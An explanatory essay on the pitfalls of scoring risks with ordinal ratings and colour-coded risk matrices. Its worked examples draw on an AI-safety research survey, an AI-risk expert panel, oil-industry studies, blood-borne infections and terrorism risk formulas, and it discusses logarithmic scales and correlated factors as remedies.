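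*Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) notes that researchers still argue over Stevens's types. A milder version seems more useful here. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on measuring the quality of search engines, holds that whether a calculation is appropriate depends on the claim someone makes with it. Reporting that the average answer was 4.75 is a harmless description of a survey, but a claim such as "fund this area before that one" should still hold if the scale's labels change.

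### One research area under four formulas

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues included a research area called "access control and interface hardening", which broadly means securing the ways that people and programs can reach an AI model. Four experts answered each question about it. Their ratings averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which multiply to 13.06. Other ways of combining the same averages give it very different ranks among the 76 areas.

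| Formula | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, answers coded 1 to 5 | 13.06 | 44th |
| Multiply, answers coded 0 to 4 | 6.56 | 48th |
| Add | 7.50 | joint 36th |
| Take the smaller average | 2.75 | joint 67th |

There is a case for each formula. Coding the answers from 0 to 4 makes sense if you read agreement as a probability, with 0% for "strongly disagree" and 100% for "strongly agree". Adding is right if the scale is logarithmic, with the five answers standing for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, for example. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists these numbers among several sets for the same five labels.

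The starting number matters because of a little algebra. If x and y are the two averages and someone adds k to every code, the product becomes

(x + k)(y + k) = xy + k(x + y) + k²

The experts' answers don't determine k, which depends on where the scale starts. Starting at 0 means k = −1, which subtracts the sum of the ratings from their product. That hurts access control because its ratings are lopsided, and lopsided ratings have a larger sum than even ones with the same product. The higher the starting number, the more the sum counts, until the ranking matches the one from adding the ratings.

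Taking the smaller rating holds up best under relabelling. Marichal and Mesiar find that, on a shared ordinal scale, the main safe ways to combine ratings rely on picking the smallest, the largest or one in between, such as the median. Both of the survey's questions use the same scale of agreement, so the team can take the smaller rating, though applying this to averages, as in the table, is not strictly justified. The team says it multiplied because an area should do well on both questions, and the smaller rating fits that reason more closely than the product does.

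Only a few of access control's comparisons with other areas are independent of the formula. Three areas have averages at least as high on both importance and tractability, and five have averages no higher on either. For the other 67, the order depends on how the formula weighs importance against tractability. A formula that increases with both averages could place access control anywhere from 4th to 71st.

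Averaging also discards information needed to apply some codings. Four answers that average 4.75 must be three 5s and a 4, but four answers that average 2.75 could be 3, 3, 3 and 2, or 5, 4, 1 and 1. If the ratings 1 to 5 are coded as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the product of the averages is 49 in the first case and 91 in the second. An area that everyone rated 4 on both questions would score 64, so it would rank above access control in the first case and below it in the second. Nobody can tell from the published averages which case is real.

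### Agreement is not size

Recoding can't fix a rating question about the wrong thing. The team's summary describes importance as the "likelihood to significantly reduce AI harms", which is the chance that an effect exceeds a threshold, regardless of by how much.

Suppose a rater is 95% sure that solving one problem would cut the risk of severe harm by 2%. The rater thinks solving another problem has a 50% chance of cutting that risk by 40% and a 50% chance of doing nothing. If the rater counts a cut of 1% or more as "significant", the honest answers are "strongly agree" and "neutral", which are scored as 5 and 3. The first problem gets the higher score, although its expected reduction is 1.9% and the second's is 20%.

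The tractability question has a similar bias. Its wording, "significant, measurable advancements", favours work whose progress is easy to measure. Nine of the top 15 areas emphasise evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while theoretical work on machine learning ranks at the bottom. Respondents commented on the many opportunities for measurable progress in evaluation methods. They may well be right that evaluation is the best use of $10 million, but the wording would have pushed the ranking in that direction anyway.

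### Range compression

A rating from 1 to 5 can make one item look at most five times as large as another, and a product of two such ratings at most 25 times as large. After averaging, the top area in the research survey scores 21.25 and the bottom one 4.67, a ratio of less than five. It would be surprising if the best and worst of 76 research areas differed by so little. This is range compression, which means giving the same or nearly the same rating to things that differ greatly in size.

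People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so their scores bunch together. eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a blog post about the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard's critique of scoring, reports his finding that 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. Moving one answer from 3 to 4 raises a product by a third, so a slight change in judgment can move an item past many others in the ranking.

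Range compression also affects the mean severities in the much more careful study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues. In the "business as usual" scenario, three of the top five risks look like this:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

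Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by 0.05 on the mean. To see what this could amount to, count only the catastrophic level and value it at its floor for physical harm, one million deaths. The expected deaths are then 215,000 and 128,000. (The level also covers financial and political catastrophes, so these are not forecasts of deaths. Both probabilities are uncertain as well, and their 95% intervals overlap slightly.)

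The two means are so close because, leaving out the catastrophic level, the remaining outcomes average 3.21 for false information and 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. On the 1-to-5 codes, this difference nearly cancels the much larger chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from "catastrophic" to "severe" lowers the mean by 0.01, and so does moving one from "minor" to "negligible". The first change replaces a 1% chance of more than a million deaths with a 1% chance of a smaller disaster, while the second affects only injuries, since nobody dies at either level.

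The effect of mitigation also looks smaller in the mean ratings. With pragmatic mitigations, the mean fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 for every risk, which suggests that such measures help about equally everywhere. The reductions in catastrophic probability varied more. The probability fell by well over half for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, but by less than half for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to 12%.

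### What better scales ask of raters

The most direct remedy is to have raters estimate the quantity itself, such as the percentage by which solving an area would reduce expected deaths from AI, instead of rating how strongly they agree that the area is important. Krisper recommends that raters give ranges or whole distributions for each factor, which a computer then combines by drawing random values thousands of times. The product then has a unit, and someone can later compare it with what happened. But raters may have little basis for their numbers, and many are not used to giving them. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, whose probabilities may be less accurate than those of practised forecasters. Some harms, such as the loss of democratic norms, also have no natural unit.

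With logarithmic scales, raters only have to judge the order of magnitude, and whoever combines the ratings adds them. Carmakers do something close to this under ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicles. Engineers rank each hazard for severity, exposure and how well a driver could control it, then add up the ranks. According to Krisper, totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 lead to four increasingly strict sets of requirements, and a total of 6 or less leads to none.

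Cases near the boundaries between steps are then the hard ones to score. The standard's examples of exposure place situations that occur "a few times a year" on one step and those that occur "once a month or more often" on the next, so it is unclear where something that happens six times a year belongs. Krisper estimates that dropping one step from the strictest set of requirements halves the development effort, which gives engineers a reason to argue over borderline cases. Rounding also reduces accuracy. If each step covers a tenfold range, two risks with identical scores on both factors can differ almost a hundredfold. With two steps for every factor of ten, as on the 80,000 Hours rubric, they can differ at most tenfold.

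Krisper's oil-leak example shows how multiplying ratings can rank the smaller risk first. A car leaks half a litre a week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every half year. On the paper's four-point scales, the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane gets 4 and 1. The products are 6 and 4, so the car ranks first, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car 26 (Krisper says about 100, apparently a slip). Adding the ratings gives a tie at 5, which is better but still doesn't reflect the nearly eightfold difference. Most of the remaining error comes from two choices in the scales. The top impact level is "more than 10 litres", so 100 litres counts the same as 11. A leak every six months also shares a level with a yearly one.

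Full distributions record the small chance of disaster that a single rating leaves out, but they take the most effort. The average expert on the risk panel claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. With five levels and two scenarios for each risk, that expert has to give more than 80 numbers, not counting the questions about who is vulnerable or responsible. Testing the scale with six experts led the researchers to raise the lower bound for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause losses of more than $10 billion a year. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion now fall in no level. The researchers decided against adding a sixth level because of the extra mental effort it would take.

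A distribution also needs levels narrow enough for one number to represent each. "Severe" physical harm runs from mass casualties to one million deaths, and the level below it ends at 99 deaths. An expert who gives "severe" a 30% probability could therefore mean between 30 and 300,000 expected deaths. That range is wider than the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information at the catastrophic level. Splitting "severe" at 10,000 deaths would improve the ranking more than reporting the mean to another decimal place.

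### When rough ratings are good enough

The survey's ranking of research areas changes less under recoding than the example of access control suggests. With the answers coded 0 to 4, the top ten areas stay in the same order. Access control drops four places, and no other area moves by more than two. If the ratings are added, the same ten areas lead, although research on the limits of language models' reasoning ties for ninth place. A funder choosing ten areas would therefore choose the same ones under any of these formulas, but a funder choosing forty would include access control if the ratings were added and not if they were multiplied.

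Rough ratings keep the broad order when the factors mostly rise together. The leading areas are then high on both importance and tractability, so the trade-off between them hardly matters. Rough ratings also work better when the items differ by much more than one step, and when the decision needs only a rough grouping into high and low. They often work less well for lists of risks, because frequent harms tend to be mild and the worst harms rare. When severity falls as likelihood rises, ratings can do worse than chance, as the risk analyst Tony Cox showed for coloured risk grids.

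Stability under recoding is weaker evidence than it looks, because every formula uses the same answers. If agreement is a poor measure of the size of an effect, all four rankings of access control have the same flaw. The best evidence for simple scoring comes from clinical prediction. According to eight2late, Hubbard accepts scores that are based on observation and real measures and checked against outcomes. His example is a paper by Dawes in which simple weighted scores beat clinicians' intuition, even when the weights themselves came from intuition. People are good at spotting which factors matter but bad at combining them in their heads, which is a reason to score AI priorities too. However, the clinical scores are trusted because they predicted results, and most AI priorities have no results yet against which to check a score.

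O'Brien and colleagues have a sensible way to treat areas that do badly on only one question, and it doesn't use the product. They list separately the areas whose importance most exceeds their tractability, with access control at the top, and suggest larger and longer programmes for security work of this kind than the $10 million over two years in their question. The list shows that experts considered these areas important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A product of 13.06 could equally belong to an area that people thought easy and only moderately useful.

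## Sorting risks into a likelihood and severity grid

Many organisations place each risk on a risk matrix, with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other, and use the colour of the cell to decide what to do. They never look at the product of likelihood and severity. Public bodies use such grids for risks as different as highway construction, disease outbreaks and terrorism (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*).

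### From two ratings to a colour

The grid's designer chooses the number of levels, describes each one and colours the cells before placing any risks. The descriptions can be vague or exact. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a severity level can be described by a word such as "catastrophic", a typical case such as a single death, or a numerical range of deaths and injuries.

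According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, safety staff generally tolerate a hazard in a green cell but not one in a red cell. If the cell is yellow, they reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and then decide whether to accept it.

The Australian vendor Nexacu publishes a template for firms to assess their uses of AI. Its grid has five levels each for likelihood and severity, and it sorts risks into five tiers instead of three colours.

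| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Near certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 2 Minor | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 3 Moderate | Medium | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| 4 Major | High | High | Very high | Very high | Extreme |
| 5 Severe | High | Very high | Very high | Extreme | Extreme |

Suppose a firm's AI assistant drafts internal reports and often invents figures, which staff then correct. This risk is likely but minor, so its tier is High. The assistant could also leak client records. That risk is rare but major, so its tier is also High. A Low risk only requires the business owner to approve the use and record the assessment. A Medium risk also requires approval from the firm's risk staff, named controls before launch and a review after 12 months.

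These tiers do not follow the product of the level numbers. Three cells have a product of 4, but a likely and negligible risk is rated Low, an unlikely and minor one Medium, and a rare and major one High. The designer gave severity more weight than likelihood, which may be sensible, but the grid doesn't show how much more.

### Which colours a grid may have

Two risks in the same cell get the same rating, so the grid gives a manager no basis for choosing between them. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%.

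The colours can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. For example, a 3×3 grid might run from 0 to 1 on both frequency and severity, with cuts at one third and two thirds. A hazard with frequency 0.34 and severity 0.34 falls in the middle cell and has a product of 0.12. A hazard with frequency 0.99 and severity 0.3 falls in the column for the mildest harms and has a product of 0.30. If the middle cell is yellow and that column is green, the green hazard's product is more than twice the yellow one's.

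Since some errors of this kind are unavoidable, Cox proposed three conditions that a grid should meet at a minimum. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), another post on the eight2late blog, explains them.

Weak consistency means that every hazard in a red cell has a larger product than every hazard in a green cell, so red and green cells can't share an edge. Suppose the middle cell of the 3×3 grid were green and its neighbour with higher severity were red. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.65 would be green with a product of 0.42, while one with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.68 would be red with a product of 0.24. Cells in the bottom row and left column can't be red either, because they include frequencies or severities close to zero. A grid therefore needs a third colour to keep red and green apart.

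Betweenness means that a small rise in both frequency and severity never moves a hazard straight from green to red. No 2×2 grid satisfies this, because a hazard at 0.49 on both axes is green and one at 0.51 on both is red.

Consistent colouring is based on the idea that equal risks should have equal colours. No grid can fully achieve this, because hazards with the same product of likelihood and severity lie on a curve, while the edges of cells are straight horizontal and vertical lines. Cox therefore applied the idea only to red and green. A cell must be red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in a green cell, and the reverse holds for green. Yellow is for cells that overlap with both or lie between them.

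Together, the conditions make every cell in the left column and the bottom row green, and allow no red in the second column or the second row from the bottom. Only one colouring of a 3×3 grid meets them, with five green cells, three yellow and one red in the top-right corner. A 4×4 grid also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red. A 5×5 grid with equal steps has two, and the one Krisper prints has 17 green cells, five yellow and three red.

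Even a grid that meets all three conditions can reliably rank only a small share of hazard pairs. On the 3×3 grid, the colours guarantee the order only between red and green, since yellow overlaps with both. If hazards are spread evenly over the cells, a random pair has a 12% chance (2 × 5/9 × 1/9) of containing one red and one green hazard. On the 4×4 grid, the chance is 22%. But *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* warns that with little data, adding levels makes assessors less sure which level is right.

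The conditions also make the corner for rare and severe hazards green. That colour is correct on these axes, because the top third of the severity axis runs only from 0.67 to 1. The worst harm in that third is 1.5 times as bad as the mildest. But the harms on an AI list range from a wrong answer to more than a million deaths, and equal steps can't represent that range.

### When likelihood falls as severity rises

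Cox's most damaging result concerns lists on which the worse harms are also the rarer ones. Take a 2×2 grid with both cuts at 0.5. Hazards in the upper half of both axes are high, hazards in the lower half of both are low, and the other two cells are medium. Suppose that every hazard on the list satisfies

frequency = 0.75 − severity

When each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, a hazard with severity 0.375 has frequency 0.375. It is rated low, with a product of 0.141. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and is rated medium, although its product is only 0.09. The product is largest when frequency and severity are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Every hazard with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 is rated low and has a product above 0.125, while every other hazard is rated medium and has a product below 0.125. No hazard is rated high, because its frequency and severity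 would have to add up to more than 1.

A manager who deals with medium hazards before low ones gets all of these comparisons backwards. If the severities spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, four in nine pairs contain one medium and one low hazard. A manager who tosses a coin for the other pairs ranks 28% of all pairs correctly on average, compared with 50% from tossing a coin for every pair. The low hazards also have a mean product of likelihood and severity of 0.135, nearly twice the medium hazards' 0.073.

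Julian Talbot, a risk specialist who defends the grids, objects that Cox's examples are badly designed and that hardly anyone uses 2×2 grids. He has a point. On the 3×3 grid with Cox's colours, the same hazards are yellow if their severity is between 0.33 and 0.42 and green otherwise, and every yellow hazard has a larger product than every green one. This is because the colour on that grid depends only on the lower of the two ratings, and along a line like this one, a hazard whose lower rating is higher also has the larger product. But most of the hazards are green, so frequent nuisances and rare disasters get the same colour.

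AI risks may well follow this pattern. Chatbots give wrong answers every day, most of which do little harm. A model that helped somebody build a biological weapon would do enormous harm, but this would happen far less often. Vatanpour and colleagues add that serious harms are rarer in most fields because risk managers have worked to prevent them.

People can also create the pattern when they fill in a risk register. Talbot recommends splitting a hazard that has several possible outcomes, so that slipping on a wet kitchen floor becomes three risks: a minor injury, a major injury and a death. This is more honest than picking one typical outcome, but it produces rows in which likelihood falls as severity rises, and nobody can add their colours up into a rating for the whole hazard. In a list of the method's limitations that Vatanpour and colleagues reproduce, ISO says that no particular number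 of low risks makes a medium one.

Some evidence suggests that AI risks depart from the pattern. For example, the Delphi panel did not regard catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities as rare. But raters may overstate the likelihood of severe events. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a study of Southeast Asian weather forecasters, found that in every country studied, forecasters who judged an event more severe also tended to put it in a higher likelihood category. If AI experts do the same, severity affects a risk's position on both axes, and a grid may show a positive correlation between likelihood and severity where the real one is negative.

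### Tests on infections, oil wells and readers

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data, using Canadian frequencies from 1987 to 1996 for 12 infections that can spread through donated blood. They rated severity in powers of ten, from 10 for infections that need little or no treatment to 100,000 for HIV. Severity and frequency had a rank correlation of −0.81, a very strong example of the pattern. They then placed the infections on a grid with logarithmic steps and four colours.

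The grid put the real infections in the right order between colours, since every yellow infection had a larger product than every green one. The Epstein-Barr virus, for example, was yellow and had a product of 90. The green infections had products from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference that the grid does not show.

To find an error, the researchers had to fit a curve to the 12 infections and use it to generate four more hazards in the gap where they had no data. Two of these were yellow, with products of 0.21 and 0.5, although the TT virus, with a product of 3, was green. Both came from the upper limit of the range that the curve predicted, so they show that the error can happen but don't measure how often it does. The products also depend partly on judgment. By the study's numbers, the TT virus poses 30 times the risk of HIV, but that depends on counting one HIV infection as 10,000 TT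 infections. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that the problem had limited practical scope in their data. They advise people to keep using grids, but to consider the likely correlation first and treat the result as one input among several.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel tested the grids in papers from the oil and gas industry. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), they narrowed 527 search results to 30 papers that both recommended a grid and demonstrated one. Most of the 30 papers had grids with inconsistent colours, including red cells that were less risky than some yellow ones.

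A higher score meant a worse risk in 25 of the papers, and a lower score did in the other five. The choice of direction can change the ranking when people multiply the ratings, though it shouldn't. Suppose one risk is rated 4 and 3 and another 5 and 2, on scales from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst. The products are 12 and 10, so the first risk takes priority. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, the ratings become 2 and 3 for the first risk and 1 and 4 for the second. The products are then 6 and 4, and the second risk takes priority because lower is now worse. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which the ascending scores put "severe losses" ahead of preventing a blowout and the reversed scores changed the order. Bratvold asked whether such a technique would survive scrutiny in court.

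The ranking of the risks also depended on the boundaries between levels. The team used a single multiplier to set the width of every level except the first and last, and in most versions of the grid, changing the multiplier changed the ranking. As with the oil leaks, an open-ended top level hides the largest differences. If every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic", a loss just over $20 million is rated as severe as one of $50 billion, roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP. The team found no published study showing that grids improve decisions.

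In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether readers understand the grids. They ran two randomised online experiments with 1,426 and 1,273 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two hypothetical flood risks and answered 18 questions that required comparing them, such as which of two measures cut a risk's likelihood the most. The likelihood levels came from the UK's National Risk Register, where each level is about five times as likely as the one below.

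In the first experiment, people who saw an ordinary grid scored 7.60 out of 18 and people who read a short paragraph of text scored 7.21, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw a grid whose cells grew larger towards the high end scored 7.75, a small but statistically significant improvement over the text.

In the second experiment, some people saw axis levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The first group scored 7.61 and the second 10.39, and the gain remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the new labels off the axis. Whether people saw a grid or a text version mattered much less. With the new labels and a separate key, people scored 10.91 with the text version and 10.32 with the ordinary grid.

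These readers were mostly new to grids and saw at most two risks at a time, whereas a company register may list dozens. Still, the usual 1-to-5 labels led people to misjudge differences even after they were told the rule.

Colour can also mislead. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, found that people favoured moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

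### What defenders use the grids for

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts all four of Cox's criticisms but argues that they matter only when people use the grid on its own. Talbot sees the grid's main value in workshops, where people who have to agree on a cell must explain what they think could happen and why. That discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. The grid also keeps the meeting moving and gives managers a quick picture of a long list of risks. Any risk in the top ten needs attention, and it matters little whether it is third or fourth.

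This is a good defence of the grid as a first sort, since separating the obvious emergencies from the trivia probably does no harm. The defence is weaker for risks near a boundary, because a risk's colour often decides whether anyone looks at it again. Talbot's reply that no tool can reliably compare more than a small share of random pairs also goes too far, since even rough estimates of expected loss can put two very unequal risks in the right order.

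Talbot sets stricter conditions for good use than most templates do. Each risk needs a stated source, event, asset at risk and consequence, because "compromise of sensitive information" could mean anything from foreign espionage to an email sent to the wrong address. Each level needs an explicit definition. Users then decide what to do through a separate comparison of costs and benefits. In Talbot's kitchen example, the leaking pipe that makes the floor wet is a low risk, but the firm should fix it anyway because calling a plumber costs so little.

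Talbot also tells raters to consider the worst *credible* outcome rather than the worst possible one. This keeps a register of slips and falls sensible. In a register of AI risks, it could exclude catastrophes, the main reason for making the register, if the raters consider them too far-fetched.

### Logarithmic axes

The most useful repair is to make the axes logarithmic, as E. S. Levine proposed in a 2012 paper that Vatanpour and colleagues cite. The lines of equal risk then become straight diagonals, and the sum of a cell's two level numbers shows which diagonal it is on.

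Suppose each level on a 5×5 grid covers a tenfold range. Within a cell, likelihood times severity then varies by at most a factor of 100, so two hazards are certain to be ranked correctly if the sums of their likelihood and severity levels differ by at least 2. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, this is true of 61% of pairs. Grouping the nine possible sums into three colours loses much of this gain.

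On logarithmic axes, if each step up in severity comes with one step down in likelihood, all the hazards have the same sum, so they tie. A tie doesn't help a manager choose, but it doesn't point to the wrong hazard as Cox's 2×2 grid does. The manager can see from the tie that the choice needs actual estimates.

In a drinking water scheme in Alberta, Canada, each level of frequency and consequence has a number, and the product of the two determines where a risk goes on the grid. Vatanpour and colleagues think this method probably avoids results that are worse than random, as long as the numbers are valid.

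### Grids in AI governance

The big AI developers manage their gravest risks mostly with thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this practice among the forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One threshold concerns capability, such as being able to help a novice make a chemical weapon. If a model crosses it, a second threshold determines whether the safeguards are good enough to deploy the model or train it further. An unlikely risk can still qualify for a threshold if there is a credible path to extreme harm. Like NIST's rule for catastrophic risks, this method takes the gravest risks out of the ranking, but it doesn't rank the risks that cross a threshold against each other.

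The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers under the code assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. They must base these assessments on model evaluations, models of how harm could unfold and monitoring after release. That is far more evidence than a workshop produces, and reducing it to a position on a 5×5 grid would discard most of it.

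Government guidance for ordinary uses of AI is closer to the traditional grid. The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) has an appendix on rating consequences, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* describes the levels in words. For access to public services, "insignificant" means a brief inconvenience, and "minor" means short-lived barriers that staff remove once they notice them. These descriptions help different officials choose the same level, but they don't show whether one moderate harm is as bad as three minor ones or three hundred.

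Nexacu's template meets the first two of Cox's conditions if Low counts as green, Extreme counts as red, and both axes run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The smallest product in an Extreme cell is 0.48, the largest in a Low cell is 0.16, and no Extreme cell touches a Low one. The template fails consistent colouring. Its three Extreme cells match the three red cells in Krisper's 5×5 grid, but 12 of that grid's 17 green cells have a higher tier in the template.

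Moving those 12 cells to Low would be a bad idea, because one of them covers rare events that could make the organisation lose its licence to operate, and it would then only record such events. The mistake is more likely to be the assumption of equal steps between levels. If the five consequence levels instead stood for losses of €1,000, €10,000, €100,000, €1 million and €10 million, and the five likelihood levels for yearly chances of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, the tiers would match expected loss.

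| Tier | Number of cells | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | €10 to €300 |
| Medium | 5 | €300 to €3,000 |
| High | 7 | €3,000 to €100,000 |
| Very high | 5 | €100,000 to €1 million |
| Extreme | 3 | €1 million to €10 million |

Adjacent tiers overlap only at their shared endpoints, though real risks would fall between these values, so some overlap would return. But the template doesn't give these numbers, and others fit its words equally well. If the likelihood levels stood for 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, a rare and major risk would cost €100 a year and be rated High, while a near-certain and negligible one would cost €1,000 and be rated Medium. The wording is also ambiguous, because "possible" means possible within a year of normal use, while "likely" means that the firm should expect the event "at some point". A fault that happens once a decade could arguably go in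 either column.

With the first set of numbers, a firm could make a severe risk possible instead of likely, which would move it from Extreme to Very high and save €2 million a year. For the same money, it could reduce a near-certain risk from severe to major, which would save €9 million a year but leave the risk at Extreme. A firm that chose the first option for the colour change would give up €7 million a year.

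## Factors that depend on each other

Cox's result about grids concerns correlation across a list, where more severe risks tend to be less likely. Likelihood and severity can also be correlated within a single risk. Someone may be unsure of both an AI accident's likelihood and its damage for the same reason, so that if one turns out to be high, the other will be too. Exact figures for each risk would remove this second correlation, which comes from uncertainty, but not the correlation across the list.

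### Why averages do not multiply

For two uncertain factors X and Y, with averages E[X] and E[Y], the average of the product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]), so it is negative if one factor tends to be high when the other is low.

Suppose a rater thinks that two worlds are equally likely. In the first, the chance of a serious AI accident next year is 0.2 and the accident would cost €100 billion. In the second, the chance is 0.02 and the cost is €10 billion. The average chance is 0.11 and the average cost is €55 billion, so their product is €6.05 billion. But the expected loss is €20 billion in the first world and €0.2 billion in the second, which average €10.1 billion. The product of the averages is €4.05 billion too low because it leaves out the covariance between chance and cost. In each world, the chance is 0.09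 from its average and the cost is €45 billion from its average. Both are above average in the first world and below average in the second, so the covariance is 0.09 × €45 billion = €4.05 billion.

Suppose the costs are swapped, so that the more likely accident costs €10 billion and the less likely one €100 billion. The averages and their product stay the same, but the expected loss is now €2 billion in both worlds. A rating form that collects only averages gives the original risk and the swapped one the same score. It also ranks both above a risk known to cost €5 billion a year, which is more than twice the expected loss of the swapped risk.

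The error grows quickly with uncertainty. Suppose each factor has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true expected loss is then the product of the averages multiplied by

e^(ρ × σ₁ × σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Take a correlation of 0.5. If one standard deviation is a factor of 3 in each quantity, the product of the averages is too low by a factor of 1.8. If it is a factor of 10, the product is too low by a factor of 14. (The formula only suits small likelihoods, because a probability can't exceed 1.) A shop estimating its losses from theft can therefore ignore the covariance more safely than someone estimating the losses from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

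### One unknown behind several factors

For many AI risks, several factors depend on how capable the systems become, which is unknown. More capable systems will probably get more access and responsibility, which makes accidents more likely, and each accident could do more damage. Capability also affects tractability, but the direction is unclear. Very capable systems may be harder to control, or they may do much of the safety research themselves.

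The table gives each of the two worlds above a tractability, which is the share of the expected loss that a research programme would prevent. The figures are based on the assumption that capable systems are harder to control.

| | Modest AI | Very capable AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an accident | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Cost of an accident | €10 billion | €100 billion | €55 billion |
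| Share of the loss prevented | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Loss prevented | €20 million | €200 million | €110 million |

Multiplying the three averages gives €333 million, about three times the true figure of €110 million. Correcting only the first two factors increases the error, because €10.1 billion × 5.5% is €556 million, about five times the true figure. If capable systems instead make research easier, so that the two percentages swap, the programme prevents €1,001 million, about three times the product of the averages.

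The survey by O'Brien and colleagues could have this problem. It asks about tractability over two years of funding but gives no date for importance. A respondent could reasonably picture today's models for one question and much more powerful models for the other, and the product of the two ratings would then describe neither situation. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues avoided the problem for likelihood and severity by never rating them separately.

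### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Terrorism analysts argued about dependent factors years before AI analysts did. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which had to decide which bridges, ports and chemical plants to protect. Several of its methods used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack.

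Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works well for natural hazards. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), people may first have used this product to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. In a flood study, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage to the buildings behind it. A weak levee doesn't make high flows more frequent. Even so, one factor can change another over time, since better levees encourage people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a levee fails.

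Terrorists look for the weakest target. Suppose analysts are certain that one of two equally valuable ports will be attacked, and they give each port a threat of 50%. One port has a vulnerability of 80% and the other 20%. The formula gives a 50% chance of a successful attack (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). An attacker who knows the vulnerabilities will choose the weaker port, so the real chance is 80%. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula for not adjusting for such correlations. He also argued that defenders can't use its scores to work out how best to divide a budget, because protecting one target changes the threat to the others.

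Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which the threat depends on what the attacker knows. Attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Since B has the higher chance of success, an analyst who multiplies the factors will predict B and protect only against B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan would work. The table gives the expected deaths under Brown and Cox's assumptions, including that an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A.

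| What the attacker can find out | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting against B alone is best only if the attacker can't find out anything. A defender who can't tell which row applies should probably choose light protection against both, which limits worst-case expected deaths to 144,000 instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice when the attacker may know more than the defender.

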